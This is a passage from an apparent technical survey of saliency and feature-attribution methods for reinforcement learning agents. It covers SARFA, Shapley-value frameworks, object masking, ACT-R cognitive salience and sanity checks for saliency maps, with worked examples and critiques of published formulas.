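The term can also penalise a feature for affecting other actions besides the chosen one. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, states the requirement strictly: a perturbation should significantly affect the action in question without affecting others. Suppose removing a piece changes the Q-values to 0, 1 and 3. The piece supported action 1 as much as the feature in A did, but it also lowered the Q-value of action 3. Its SARFA score is 0.58, lower than A's 0.62.

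### Evidence on the relevance term

Puri and colleagues tested the two components separately on puzzles in which expert players had marked the important pieces. The harmonic mean of $\Delta p$ and $K$ matched the experts' markings better than either component alone, and better than their average, geometric mean or minimum. This supports using the formula to find the pieces that strong players consider part of a tactic. It does less to settle the dispute, because the experts marked pieces that were important for playing the correct move and may well have left out pieces that only made other moves worse.

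Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), however, argue in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a saliency map for the chosen action does not explain why the agent preferred it to the other candidates. They score each feature for every action and assign it to the action with the highest score. For example, a pellet of food to the west of Pac-Man would normally be assigned to "west". Each feature then counts as a vote for its action, with nearby features given more weight or distant ones left out. In tests on Atari games and a simplified Pac-Man, the researchers check how often the winning action is the one the agent took.

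One of the methods compared with SARFA sets a feature to zero and measures the drop in the action's softmax share. This is SARFA's specificity without the relevance term. It agreed with the agent more often than SARFA did in eight of ten comparisons, and SARFA led by one percentage point in the other two. On the simplified Pac-Man, it agreed 68% of the time to SARFA's 65% under one voting rule, and 66% to 52% under the other. Neither method got above 46% on the games with image input, so these votes are a crude model of the agent. Still, there is no sign in these results that relevance helps to recover the agent's choices.

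Chen and colleagues also noticed that SARFA assigned nearby food to the wrong directions late in a game, when little food was left. They suspect that $K$ dominates the score at that stage, but they could not explain why. It may be because each pellet is then a large part of the remaining reward, so removing it changes the values of all the other moves.

The broader distinction between explaining a choice and explaining a situation has held up better. Huber and colleagues compared five perturbation methods on four Atari games and concluded that an agent's choice of action calls for different saliency methods than its estimate of the state value. None of the SARFA maps they examined marked the score display, which all the other methods regularly marked. The display shows how well the agent is doing but provides very little information about which way to move.

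### Cases that need a convention

Puri and colleagues give the range of the score as 0 to 1, which assumes that perturbing a feature lowers the chosen action's share, but a perturbation can also raise that share. If the Q-values change from 2, 1 and 0 to 3, 1 and 0, the share goes up from 0.67 to 0.84, $\Delta p$ is −0.18 and the formula returns −0.43. A harmonic mean has no sensible interpretation when an input is negative, and the formula divides by zero when $\Delta p$ equals $-K$. The simplest convention is to set the score to zero whenever $\Delta p$ is negative, but this discards the fact that the feature counted against the move.

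Such features can be informative. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) divides an engine's estimate of White's winning chances among the pieces and keeps the sign of each piece's score. In one position, a white pawn's score favours Black because the pawn blocks White's checkmate in some variations. This explains the value of the position, not the choice of a move, but a signed version of $\Delta p$ could reveal obstacles to a move in the same way.

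Removing a piece can also change which moves are legal, and SARFA compares only the moves that are legal both before and after. If the bishop itself is removed, the move to b6 no longer exists and $\Delta p$ has no value. Puri and colleagues' map for a queen sacrifice still highlights the queen that makes the move, so their program must have some rule for this case. The comparison also excludes moves that become legal only after the removal. A piece can therefore gain salience by making a rival move bad, but not by blocking it.

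Removing some pieces produces an illegal position. Puri and colleagues never remove a king, and they skip any other piece whose removal would break the rules. Spinnato also keeps both kings but handles the other cases by giving the turn to the opposite side. If the engine still rejects the position, Spinnato scores it as a draw. This keeps every piece in the calculation, but some of the evaluations are invented.

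The units of the Q-values also affect the scores, because the softmax has no scaling constant. Chess engines usually report values in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. If one move leads another by 10 centipawns, the softmax gives it about 22,000 times the other's share when the values are in centipawns, but only 1.1 times when they are in pawns. In the worked example, dividing all the Q-values by ten would cut A's score from 0.62 to 0.09. Scores from agents with different reward scales are therefore not comparable, and even the ranking of features within one map can depend on the units.

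Puri and colleagues acknowledge two further limits of SARFA. Like blurring, it cannot highlight an absence that makes a chess move work, such as an empty square or an open file. They suggest adding pieces to address this. SARFA also perturbs one feature at a time, so two knights that both guard b6 could each score close to zero, like the direction and the distance on the road sign.

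## Dividing credit among features with Shapley values

An agent walks clockwise around a grid of four squares. It observes two features, the number and the colour of the square it is on. Square 1 is the only red square, and the agent always moves east from it. Either feature alone identifies this square, so a method that removes one feature at a time gives both a score of zero, even though the agent would have no basis for choosing a direction if both were hidden.

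The same problem arises with Beechey and colleagues' road-sign car. They use this gridworld to illustrate a method that tries every combination of known and unknown features. The method is based on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group of players achieves together. Here the players are features, and the characteristic function $v(C)$ is the agent's output when only the features in the set $C$ are known.

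Imagine starting with no known features and revealing them one by one in a random order. Each feature gets credit for the change in the output when it appears, and its Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

$F$ is the set of all $n$ features, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $C$ come before feature $i$.

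Suppose an action has a probability of 0.25 when neither of two features is known, 0.5 when either one is known and 1 when both are. Whichever feature is revealed first adds 0.25 and the other adds 0.5, so each averages 0.375. On the red square, either feature alone raises the probability of moving east from 0.25 to 1. Whichever is revealed first adds 0.75 and the other adds nothing, so each again averages 0.375.

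| | Both features needed | Either feature enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability with neither known | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Probability with one known | 0.5 | 1 |
| Probability with both known | 1 | 1 |
| Score of each feature, removing one at a time | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each feature | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The Shapley value corrects the misleading zeros, but it gives the same scores in two different cases. In one, hiding a single feature halves the probability of the action, while in the other it has no effect.

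Shapley proved that this is the only way of dividing credit that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between the output with all features known and the output with none known.
- Linearity: if an output is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every combination of the others get the same score.
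- Nullity: a feature that never makes a difference gets zero.

Nullity doesn't follow from the other three axioms, although Beechey and colleagues state that it does. Dividing the total equally among all features satisfies the other three but still gives credit to a feature that does nothing. This error doesn't affect their results, since they assume all four axioms. A more important limitation is that the axioms only concern how to divide the credit once someone has chosen $v$. They don't determine which output to explain or what the agent does when a feature is unknown.

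### What it means for a feature to be unknown

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) introduced SVERL, a framework for making these choices. The extended version from 2025 defines separate characteristic functions for behaviour, outcomes and predictions. All three use the states that match the current one on the known features, weighted by how often the agent visits them.

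- For behaviour, $v(C)$ is the average probability of a given action over the matching states. The features are unknown for a single decision, and nothing happens afterwards.
- For the outcome, $v(C)$ is the return from the current state if the agent uses those averaged probabilities there and its normal policy everywhere else. The features are unknown every time the agent visits this state, but known in all other states.
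- For prediction, $v(C)$ is the average value estimate over the matching states. The features are unknown only to whoever is making the estimate. The agent is assumed to act with full information throughout.

The three can differ a great deal, as another of their gridworlds shows. The grid has two columns and four rows, with the square above the bottom-left corner missing. The agent starts in either bottom corner with equal probability. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the top row adds 10. A move into the gap or off the grid also gives −1 but leaves the agent where it is. The agent steps right and then goes up three times from the bottom-left corner, for a return of 6, and goes straight up from the bottom-right corner, for a return of 7.

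The features are the agent's column and row. The agent spends a seventh of its time in the bottom-left corner and the rest in the right-hand column, where it always goes up. Without either feature, an agent in the corner therefore moves right with probability 1/7 and otherwise bumps into the gap. It needs seven attempts on average to get out, so its return is 7 − 7 = 0. The column alone identifies the corner, because the agent never visits any other square on the left. The row alone leaves two possible squares, and the agent visits the other one twice as often as the corner.

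| | Probability of moving right | Expected return | Predicted return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither known | 0.14 | 0 | 7.71 |
| Column known | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Row known | 0.33 | 4 | 6.67 |
| Both known | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Shapley value of the column | 0.76 | 4 | −1.19 |
| Shapley value of the row | 0.10 | 2 | −0.52 |

The probabilities and expected returns come from Beechey and colleagues, and the predictions follow from their definition. Knowing the column helps the agent get out of the corner, so the column's outcome score is positive. Its prediction score is negative because the corner is the worst square the agent visits, and learning that the agent is there lowers the estimate. An engineer who mistook the prediction scores for contributions to performance would conclude that the column hurts the agent, when it adds 4 to the return.

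The outcome scores also depend on how long the features stay unknown. If they were unknown only on the first visit to the corner, the agent would bump into the gap at most once. The return with neither feature known would be 5.14 instead of 0, and the outcome scores would be 0.76 for the column and 0.10 for the row. The column's score would be nearly eight times the row's, instead of twice. The 2023 paper also has a global version, in which the features are unknown in every state for the whole episode. In that version, the return from the corner with neither feature known falls to −0.5.

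An agent that bumps into the same gap six times on average is an odd model of missing information, since an agent with a memory might try another direction after the first failure. Beechey and colleagues considered training new agents without the features, but a new agent would be solving a different problem and might behave nothing like the original. Of all policies that use only the known features, their averaged policy imitates the original most closely, as measured by mean squared error. This makes sense for explaining a particular agent, but the scores don't measure how well an agent could learn to do without a feature.

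### Were earlier uses wrong?

Researchers had been applying Shapley values to agents for several years before this framework, usually with the SHAP software package. The 2023 paper calls these earlier uses "incorrect or incomplete". Part of its argument concerns value functions, such as those in a gridworld where the best move is always north. Explaining the Q-value of moving north gives the row a score of −0.5 in one of the starting squares, even though the agent would go north and get the same return whatever it knew.

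Tic-Tac-Toe shows the opposite error. Against a perfect opponent, an agent that plays perfectly always draws, so every position has a value of zero and every feature gets a score of zero. But if the opponent has two marks in a row, the agent will lose unless it sees them and blocks. The outcome explanation gives those two marks the highest scores.

These examples show that scores for a value function don't measure contributions to performance. Beechey and colleagues' 2023 claim that the scores have no relation to performance or behaviour is too strong, as an example in their 2025 paper shows. An agent rolls two dice and can re-roll either of them, aiming for a total of at least 10. In every state, a die has a negative score for the value estimate exactly when the best policy is to re-roll it. The 2025 paper also treats scores for value functions as legitimate explanations of predictions,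 so the main fault in the earlier work was how it interpreted the scores.

Scores for policies face the more modest criticism that they explain why an agent chose an action but not whether the choice mattered, as with the sign at the road-sign car's first junction. This is correct, but it makes the explanation incomplete only for someone who wants to know about performance.

Beechey and colleagues object more strongly to studies that average the chosen actions themselves when features are unknown. In Pong, suppose up is action 0, stay is action 1 and down is action 2. If an agent goes up in half of the states that match the known features and down in the other half, its average action is 1, or "stay", even though it never stays. Averaging the probability of each action avoids this problem. Averaging the actions themselves is fine when they are amounts, such as how far to turn a joint.

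The 2023 paper also claims that the earlier studies implicitly assumed that features are independent, because SHAP fills in missing features as if they were. This is wrong about at least one study on its list. *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) tests the effect of dropping that assumption. It uses both standard SHAP and causal SHAP to explain one trained agent, which controls a robot arm that moves a lever. Causal SHAP uses a diagram, drawn up by the researchers, of which features affect which.

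The agent's eight inputs include three joint angles and the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever. These inputs overlap because the joint angles determine where the gripper is. While the arm was pushing the lever, the standard method gave more credit to the distances and causal SHAP gave more to the joint angles. Remman and colleagues prefer the causal result because the agent directly controls the joints and so needs their positions. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the inputs and watching the arm. The diagram also had a known error, because the software forced them to treat the gripper's opening as an effect of the joint angles.

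The charge that the earlier studies were incomplete is fair, because they did not explain outcomes. "Incorrect" is a fair description only of those that averaged the numbers assigned to actions or presented value-function scores as explanations of behaviour.

Even the framework's creators over-interpreted its scores. In a taxi example, the 2023 paper explained in detail why the taxi's row contributed more to its return than its column did. The 2025 paper reports that the two scores had been swapped by accident. A plausible explanation of why a feature matters is therefore weak evidence that its score is right.

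### Filling in missing features

The same agent can get different scores depending on how a method fills in missing features, as the robot arm example shows. SVERL normally averages over matching states (the conditional approach), while SHAP draws the missing values as if they were independent of the known ones (the marginal approach).

The road-sign car that follows only directions passes two signs, "right, 10 miles" and then "left, 2 miles". At the first sign, the two approaches give these scores for turning right:

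| | Direction | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0 |

The conditional approach gives half the credit to the distance, which the car never uses. On this route, a distance of 10 miles always appears with a right arrow, so knowing the distance is enough to predict the turn. The marginal approach assigns the credit correctly, but it requires evaluating the car's response to a sign reading "left, 10 miles", which the car never encounters. This is harmless for a car with such a simple rule, but not necessarily for a neural network.

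Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional approach for this reason. They add that neural networks tend to use every input at least slightly, so it rarely matters that an unused feature gets exactly zero credit. This second argument seems weak, because giving half the credit to a feature the network uses only slightly is a serious error for anyone who wants to know how the network works.

In Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle move almost together, so conditional scores would give them nearly equal credit whichever one the agent was following, and could not reveal the shortcut. Conditional scores are better suited to finding which features carry information about the agent's actions. Marginal scores are closer to what an engineer looking for a shortcut needs, provided that the network behaves sensibly on the unrealistic inputs.

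### Cost and approximation

Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating $v$ for every combination of features, and $n$ features have $2^n$ combinations. Each value of $v$ is an average over states. Minesweeper on a four-by-four board has 16 features and about 175,000 states, so one explanation can involve about 11 billion terms. Beechey and colleagues describe this as the limit of what is feasible.

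*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) replaces these calculations with trained neural networks, in a method called FastSVERL. To explain behaviour, one network receives a state with some features masked and learns to predict the probability that the agent's policy gives to an action in the full state. Different states can look the same once features are masked, so the network's best prediction is the average probability over those states, which is the $v(C)$ that the framework requires.

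A second network takes the full state and outputs a score $\hat\phi_i$ for every feature. Its training minimises the average of

$$\Big( v(C) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in C} \hat\phi_i \Big)^2$$

over many combinations $C$, drawn with weights that match the Shapley formula. The method then adds the same amount to every score so that the total is correct. On the red square, for example, the network would learn a score of 0.75 for each feature. The total should be 0.75 rather than 1.5, so the correction subtracts 0.375 from each and gives the exact answer. Once trained, the network scores all the features of a new state in a single run.

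Explaining outcomes is harder because each combination of features in each state creates a slightly different policy with its own return. FastSVERL trains one value network for all these policies, with the state being explained and the known features as extra inputs.

Beechey and Şimşek checked accuracy on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, where exact values are available. The mean squared error of the outcome scores fell below 0.01, which means a typical error of less than 0.1 in a game where returns range from −2 to 1. For behaviour and prediction, they could also check a version with 15 features and over 100,000 states, where errors were also low.

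The largest version has 36 features and at least 280 billion states. To explain behaviour in this version, the first network needed about 1.2 million training updates and the second about 0.7 million, almost the same as in a version with 24 features. In tests on gridworlds of different sizes, the number of updates grew with the number of states but hardly at all with the number of features. This is a big improvement on an amount of computation that doubles with every added feature. The researchers did not record computing time, so it isn't clear how long the method takes in practice.

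Nobody can check the accuracy of the scores in the large versions, because the exact values are infeasible to compute. Training converged reliably, but this only shows that the second network learned to fit the output of the first. In the small game, errors in the first network carried over into the scores.

A variant avoids this by dropping the first network. Whenever training needs $v(C)$, it picks one matching state from the agent's past experience and uses the policy's output there, which is noisy but correct on average. For behaviour in the small game, this halved the total training time and was as accurate as training on exact values. It saved little time for outcomes, where training the value network takes most of the time. It may also work less well in large games, because when most features are known, the only matching state on record may be the current one, and the unknown features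 would then appear to have no effect.

Images have far more features than any of these games. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) studies Atari agents that receive four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. It uses a network to compress these into 16 features and defines their Shapley values with the conditional approach. To summarise a feature's importance over many states, it averages the absolute values of that feature's scores. Beechey and colleagues prove that signed scores for behaviour always average to zero over the states an agent visits, so they would be useless for this summary.

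One of the agents that Qian and colleagues trained on Ms. Pac-Man took the same action throughout its recorded games, and all 16 features had scores close to zero. These scores are correct, since no feature affected what the agent did. The scores are harder to use for agents that vary their actions, because the 16 features are numbers that a network computed from the whole image. A high score for one of them does not show whether the agent was responding to a ghost, a pellet or a wall.

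## Salience in terms of features that people can name

In the game Ms. Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze, eating pellets and cherries and avoiding ghosts, except at certain times when the ghosts are edible. If a saliency map highlights a patch around a ghost just before the agent turns right, the agent may be fleeing the ghost, chasing it, or reacting to a pellet beside it. The map highlights the same pixels in all three cases, so the reader has to guess the concept behind them. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) had this problem with a gradient map of their own agent in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*. The map showed roughly which area mattered, but not which objects mattered or why the agent went right.

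To fix this, they scored whole objects. Another group at Carnegie Mellon University scored any feature that a person can put into words, including relations such as "the green beacon is in the way".

### Masking one object at a time

Object saliency starts with template matching. A program slides a small picture of an object, such as a ghost, across the frame and looks for places where the two match closely. It then paints over one of the objects it has found in the background colour, which gives a new situation $s_o$, and computes the change in the Q-value of the agent's chosen action $a$:

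$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

Unlike the blur score, $w$ keeps its sign. Iyer and colleagues call an object with a positive score "good", because the agent predicts more reward with the object than without it, and one with a negative score "bad". Pellets, cherries and edible ghosts should have positive scores and dangerous ghosts negative ones, so the sign helps to show whether the agent treats the marked ghost as edible or dangerous. *Explanation of Reinforcement Learning Model in Dynamic Multi-Agent System* (2020), which turns these scores into verbal explanations, subtracts in the opposite order, so its signs are reversed.

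The method takes little computation. Iyer and colleagues estimate that it needs $2k$ runs of the network for $k$ objects, but $k+1$ are enough, because the original frame has to be run only once. A frame with ten objects takes 11 runs, compared with 256 for Greydanus and colleagues' blur map.

The sign is easy to misread, though. Suppose a ghost is approaching from the left, with these invented Q-values:

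| | Q-value of right | Q-value of left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ghost present | 10 | 2 |
| Ghost masked | 13 | 14 |

The agent goes right, and the ghost's score is 10 − 13 = −3. The negative score means that the ghost lowers the return the agent expects from going right. The ghost is still the reason for going right, since left would be the better move without it.

Object saliency also leaves out anything without a template. Iyer and colleagues' maps omit the walls of the maze, although the walls determine where Ms. Pac-Man can go. Masking an object does not show which of its properties matter either. To test this, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) changes one property at a time in a game with tanks, cities and forts. The agent's input has separate layers for friends and enemies, so moving a tank's pixels from one layer to the other turns a friend into an enemy. Other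 changes make a big object small or alter an object's health by 30%. This produces five maps, one for each kind of property.

A relation between objects is harder to handle this way because it has no pixels of its own. Painting over the green beacon removes both the beacon and the fact that it is in the way.

### Predicting an agent from remembered cases

In *Cognitive-Level Salience for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2019) measure the salience of named features instead of pixels. They record an agent's decisions as a set of memories, each with the values of the features and the action the agent took. A model uses these memories to predict what the agent will do in a new situation. The salience of a feature is the rate at which the prediction changes as the feature changes.

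The model comes from ACT-R, a computational theory of the human mind that psychologists use to simulate memory and decision-making. Its prediction is a weighted average of the remembered actions, in which memories of similar situations weigh more. ACT-R researchers call this blending. Let $f_k$ be the current value of feature $k$, $v_{ik}$ its value in memory $i$, and $a_i$ the action in that memory, written as a number (for example, 1 if the agent chose the orange beacon and 0 if it did not). Each memory gets a match score:

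$$M_i = B_i + \mu \sum_k \text{Sim}(f_k, v_{ik})$$

The similarity, Sim, is zero for a perfect match and negative otherwise. The mismatch penalty $\mu$ sets how much a mismatch counts against a memory. $B_i$ is higher for recent and frequent memories, which makes the model more like a person. Cranford, Somers and colleagues (2020) explain in *Cognitive Salience of Features in Cyber-attacker Decision Making* that the team left $B_i$ out for agents because there is no reason to expect an agent's memories to decay.

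A softmax turns the match scores into retrieval probabilities, and the prediction $V$ follows from those:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{M_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{M_j/\tau}}, \qquad V = \sum_i P_i a_i$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the best matches dominate. To find the salience of feature $k$, write $s_{ik}$ for the derivative of $\text{Sim}(f_k, v_{ik})$ with respect to $f_k$. A small increase in $f_k$ changes each match score at the rate $\mu s_{ik}$. The probabilities still have to add up to 1, so a memory becomes more likely only if its match improves faster than the average:

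$$\frac{\partial P_i}{\partial f_k} = \frac{\mu}{\tau} P_i \Big( s_{ik} - \sum_j P_j s_{jk} \Big)$$

Multiplying by the remembered actions and adding up gives the salience:

$$S_k = \frac{\mu}{\tau} \sum_i P_i \Big( s_{ik} - \sum_j P_j s_{jk} \Big) a_i$$

The formula that Somers and colleagues print lacks the final $a_i$. Without it, the gains and losses in probability cancel and every feature gets a score of zero in every situation, so the printed formula can't be right. *A Novel Approach to Intrusion Detection Using a Cognitively-Inspired Algorithm* (Thomson, Cranford and colleagues, 2024) has the same omission. Cranford and colleagues print the formula with the remembered value, $a_i$, and so does the documentation of PyACTUp, a Carnegie Mellon software package for this kind of model.

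The smallest useful example has one feature and two memories. In the first memory, the feature was 0 and the agent took action 0. In the second, the feature was 1 and the agent took action 1. Similarity is minus the squared distance, $-(f - v)^2$, and $\mu/\tau$ is 2.

| | Feature now 0.5 | Feature now 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of retrieving the first memory | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Probability of retrieving the second memory | 0.50 | 0.12 |
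| Predicted action | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Slope of similarity, first memory | −1 | 0 |
| Slope of similarity, second memory | 1 | 2 |
| Average slope | 0 | 0.24 |
| Salience | 1 | 0.42 |

Only the second memory contributes to the sum, because the first has an action value of 0. At 0.5 the salience is 2 × 0.50 × (1 − 0) = 1, and at 0 it is 2 × 0.12 × (2 − 0.24) = 0.42.

The score falls as the model's prediction becomes more certain. If $\mu/\tau$ is 10 instead of 2, the predicted action is almost exactly 0 when the feature is 0 and almost exactly 1 when it is 1. The feature then determines the action, yet its salience at 0 is only 0.0009. Cognitive salience, as Somers and colleagues call their measure, therefore shares a weakness with pixel gradients, since both can vanish for a feature that determines the output.

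Yes-or-no features raise a further difficulty because ACT-R models often use a similarity that falls linearly with distance, which has no derivative where the current value equals the remembered one. On a yes-or-no feature, every memory either matches exactly or differs completely, so the modeller has to choose a smooth similarity or adopt a convention for exact matches. PyACTUp users must supply the derivative themselves.

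### A faulty package loader

Somers and colleagues tried the method on a program that loads supplies onto a drone for a lost hiker. The program is hand-written, with no reinforcement learning, and the researchers gave it known faults. It always loads food and a radio, whether or not the hiker needs them, and it never loads water. Only first aid depends on the hiker's needs. The memories cover all 16 combinations of the four needs, and the model then predicts the load for a hiker who needs everything except water:

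| Item | Needed | Predicted load | Salience of the four needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food | Yes | 1 | About 0.00000001 |
| Radio | Yes | 1 | About 0.00000001 |
| Water | No | 0 | 0 |
| First aid | Yes | 0.68 | Near zero except for the need for first aid |

The predictions alone look fine, since rounding them gives exactly what the hiker needs. The zeros in the last column show the fault, which is that water stays off the drone whether or not the hiker needs it. Running the model again for a hiker who needs water would show this more simply, because the prediction would still be 0.

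The formula explains these numbers, because if $a_i$ is the same in every memory, it can be factored out of the sum, and the remaining terms add up to zero. The tiny values for food and radio are therefore probably rounding errors, and Somers and colleagues read too much into them by taking them as a sign of weak influence. Water has no rounding error because every term is multiplied by 0. The researchers' program must have included the factor missing from their printed formula, because otherwise the score for first aid would also have been zero.

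PyACTUp's documentation describes a further step that could hide this. It divides each feature's score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores, which puts the results between −1 and 1. For food, this would inflate four rounding errors so that at least one had an absolute value of 0.5 or more. For water, it would divide zero by zero, so it is safer to look at the raw scores before applying this step.

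The description of the loader test also doesn't match its results. Somers and colleagues describe memories that record success or failure for each item, so leaving out water is a success if the hiker doesn't need it and a failure otherwise. With such memories, the prediction for water would depend on the need for water, and its salience would not be zero. The published numbers make sense only if the memories recorded what the program loaded.

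### A beacon in the way

The best-known test of the approach uses the strategy game StarCraft II. In a small mission, an agent sends a marine to either a green beacon with a low reward or an orange beacon with a high reward. Sometimes the green beacon lies directly between the marine and the orange one. A person would steer the marine around it, but the agent always clicks on the orange beacon, so the marine walks into the green one and collects the lower reward.

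The agent may not have learned how to go around, or it may not have distinguished blocked paths from clear ones. Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2018) investigated this in *Explaining Decisions of a Deep Reinforcement Learner with a Cognitive Architecture*, a year before they published the salience formula. Each memory in their model held the name of a situation, the action that an expert would choose there, and 256 numbers describing the activity of one layer of the agent's network. In a new situation, the model recalled the memory with the most similar network activity, regardless of the situation's name.

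The model predicted the agent's action 99.95% of the time when only the green beacon was present, and about 89% of the time when only the orange beacon was. When both were present, it often confused blocked and clear paths, predicting "go around" in 64% of blocked situations and 51% of clear ones. In a two-dimensional plot of the network's activity, blocked and clear situations overlapped completely. The researchers concluded that the agent had never learned the concept "blocking".

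That is probably right, but the evidence has two gaps. First, if the layer's activity had been the same for blocked and clear paths, the model should have chosen "go around" equally often in both, so the difference of 13 percentage points may mean that the layer weakly encodes the distinction. Second, the layer determines only the type of action, such as a click. A different branch of the network determines where on the screen to click, which is where blocking matters. The fact that the agent never avoided the green beacon is better evidence.

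The 2019 paper added salience scores. The memories now held the agent's actual choices, and the model correctly predicted that the agent would choose the orange beacon when the green one was in the way. The orange beacon's presence had by far the largest influence on this prediction. The green beacon's presence had a small negative score, and blocking had a larger negative one. Somers and colleagues argue that these scores, together with the absence of any "go around" action, would show a user that the agent lacks that concept.

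The score for blocking does not fit this explanation very well. If the agent ignores blocking, the score should be zero. A simplified model shows how an ignored feature can get a score anyway. Take four memories: green beacon only, orange beacon only, both with a clear path, and both with a blocked path. The agent selects orange whenever it is present. With the similarity and the value of $\mu/\tau$ from the earlier example, and without network activity, the scores for selecting orange in a blocked situation are:

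| Feature | Effect on the agent's choice of removing it | Salience in the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orange beacon present | Switches to green | 0.062 |
| Green beacon blocks the path | None | 0.053 |
| Green beacon present | None | −0.001 |

Blocking scores almost as high as the orange beacon, although it does not affect the agent's choice. The green beacon can block the path only if the orange one is also present. The label "blocking" therefore makes the situation less similar to the memory with only a green beacon, the one case in which the agent did not select orange. (The published score has the opposite sign, but the model that produced it also compared network activity.) A user who relied on the score would wrongly conclude that the agent responds to blocking.

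### Explaining an imitation

The scores in that table are correct derivatives of the model's prediction, but the model is only an imitation of the agent. *Cognitively-plausible reinforcement learning in epidemiological agent-based simulations* (2025) describes a closely related memory model as a smoother over stored cases, in contrast to neural networks, which build abstract representations from their training cases. The two kinds of model can match on every recorded decision and still respond differently when a feature changes.

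In Pong, an agent that follows the ball and one that follows the opponent's paddle would produce almost the same memories and therefore almost the same scores. Including network activity in the memories, as the beacon models did, makes the imitation reflect the agent more closely, but the loader model used only behaviour.

The list of features is another weak point, because people choose it and any feature they don't think of gets no score. If the list for Pong included the ball's height but not the opponent's paddle, the model would attribute the paddle's influence to the ball.

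One partial check is how well the model predicts the agent. In *Cognitive Architectures for Introspecting Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Mitsopoulos, Somers and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to reach a goal guarded by a predator on a 10-by-10 grid. The agent learned to stand still two steps from the predator, which lured the predator into attacking and drew it away from the goal. The memories described each situation with eight numbers: the angle and distance to the goal and to the predator, and the distances to the four walls.

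The scores fit this strategy. Just before the agent stood still, the angle to the goal had the most influence on its move. When it stood still, the distance to the predator mattered far more. But the model predicted only about 85% of the agent's moves. Mitsopoulos and colleagues argue that this figure isn't very informative, because going left and then down leads to the same square as going down and then left. They also let the model play, and it reached the goal in 94% of games, against 100% for the agent. This is a good defence of the model as a description of the agent's strategy, but it works less well for salience, which explains single moves, because when the model predicts the wrong move, its scores explain a move the agent didn't make.

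How the model represents actions also matters. For a drone with 15 possible movements, Somers and colleagues averaged the numbers assigned to the movements and rounded the result, 6.8, to movement 7, which is forward and to the left. That happened to be a safe path, but averaging can give a movement that the drone never makes, just as averaging "up" and "down" in Pong can give "stay". The grid model avoids this by predicting a separate probability for each action.

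Somers and colleagues accept an imitation of the agent because they want explanations that people can use. They argue that pixel maps often don't give a consistent account of what an agent responds to, and that users struggle to interpret them. A network can also respond to any number of features, and they point out that an explanation listing them all would leave the user to work out which ones matter. They expect ACT-R's built-in limits, which are based on human cognition, to keep explanations to a manageable size. They deliberately take the vocabulary from experts so that they can detect when an agent lacks a concept that an expert would use.

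They also see relying on behaviour as an advantage, because the same method works for any program and for people. Mitsopoulos, Somers and colleagues use it to model both the agent and its human user in *Toward a Psychology of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Cognitive Architecture* (2021). Thomson, Cranford and Lebiere apply it to systems that detect network intrusions in *Investigating Cognitive Salience and SHAPley Values for Model Explainability* (2025). They force the memory model to make the same decisions as the system they want to explain, then compare the memory model's scores with Shapley values.

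These are good reasons to use cognitive salience to generate hypotheses in plain words, such as "the agent stands still because of its distance from the predator", but they don't make the scores evidence about the network. The method relies on predicting the agent's next move from similar past cases, as a person who has watched the agent for a long time does. It can therefore lead to the same mistakes, such as concluding that the agent responds to blocked paths when it actually responds to the orange beacons that always appeared with them.

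## Testing whether a saliency map reflects the agent's network

The fidelity of a saliency map is how closely its scores reflect what the agent's network computes. A model of an agent can predict its choices correctly and still produce scores with low fidelity. For example, the score for blocked paths was wrong because the StarCraft II agent ignored those paths. This error was noticeable because the agent's behaviour was so simple. For most agents, the correct scores are unknown, so a map cannot be checked against them.

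Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, rebuilt the Atari console as a program that gradients can pass through, so that researchers can check an explanation of the machine against its known wiring. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon, yet the plain gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is exactly zero, because the cannon's position is a whole number that a tiny change in the input cannot shift. A smoothed gradient recovers the connection. But the console is not a learned agent, and Maier and colleagues have not yet ranked saliency methods on it, so tests of agents' saliency maps are still indirect.

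When there is no answer key, marking sensible things is not enough to make a map trustworthy. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared maps of an image classifier with the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without access to the classifier. Some of the pictures looked strikingly alike. A common variant of the gradient map has a similar problem. It multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness, so every black pixel scores zero, whatever the network computes. In a game with a black background, this map would pick out the ball, the paddles and the score display even for an untrained network, and most viewers would probably find it convincing. For the same reason, Huber and colleagues warn that user studies alone may only measure how convincing a map looks.

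### Randomising the network layer by layer

Adebayo and colleagues' main test destroys what the network has learned and checks whether the map changes:

1. Make a saliency map of an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and make a new map of the same image.
3. Randomise the next layer as well, make another map, and continue until no learned weights are left.
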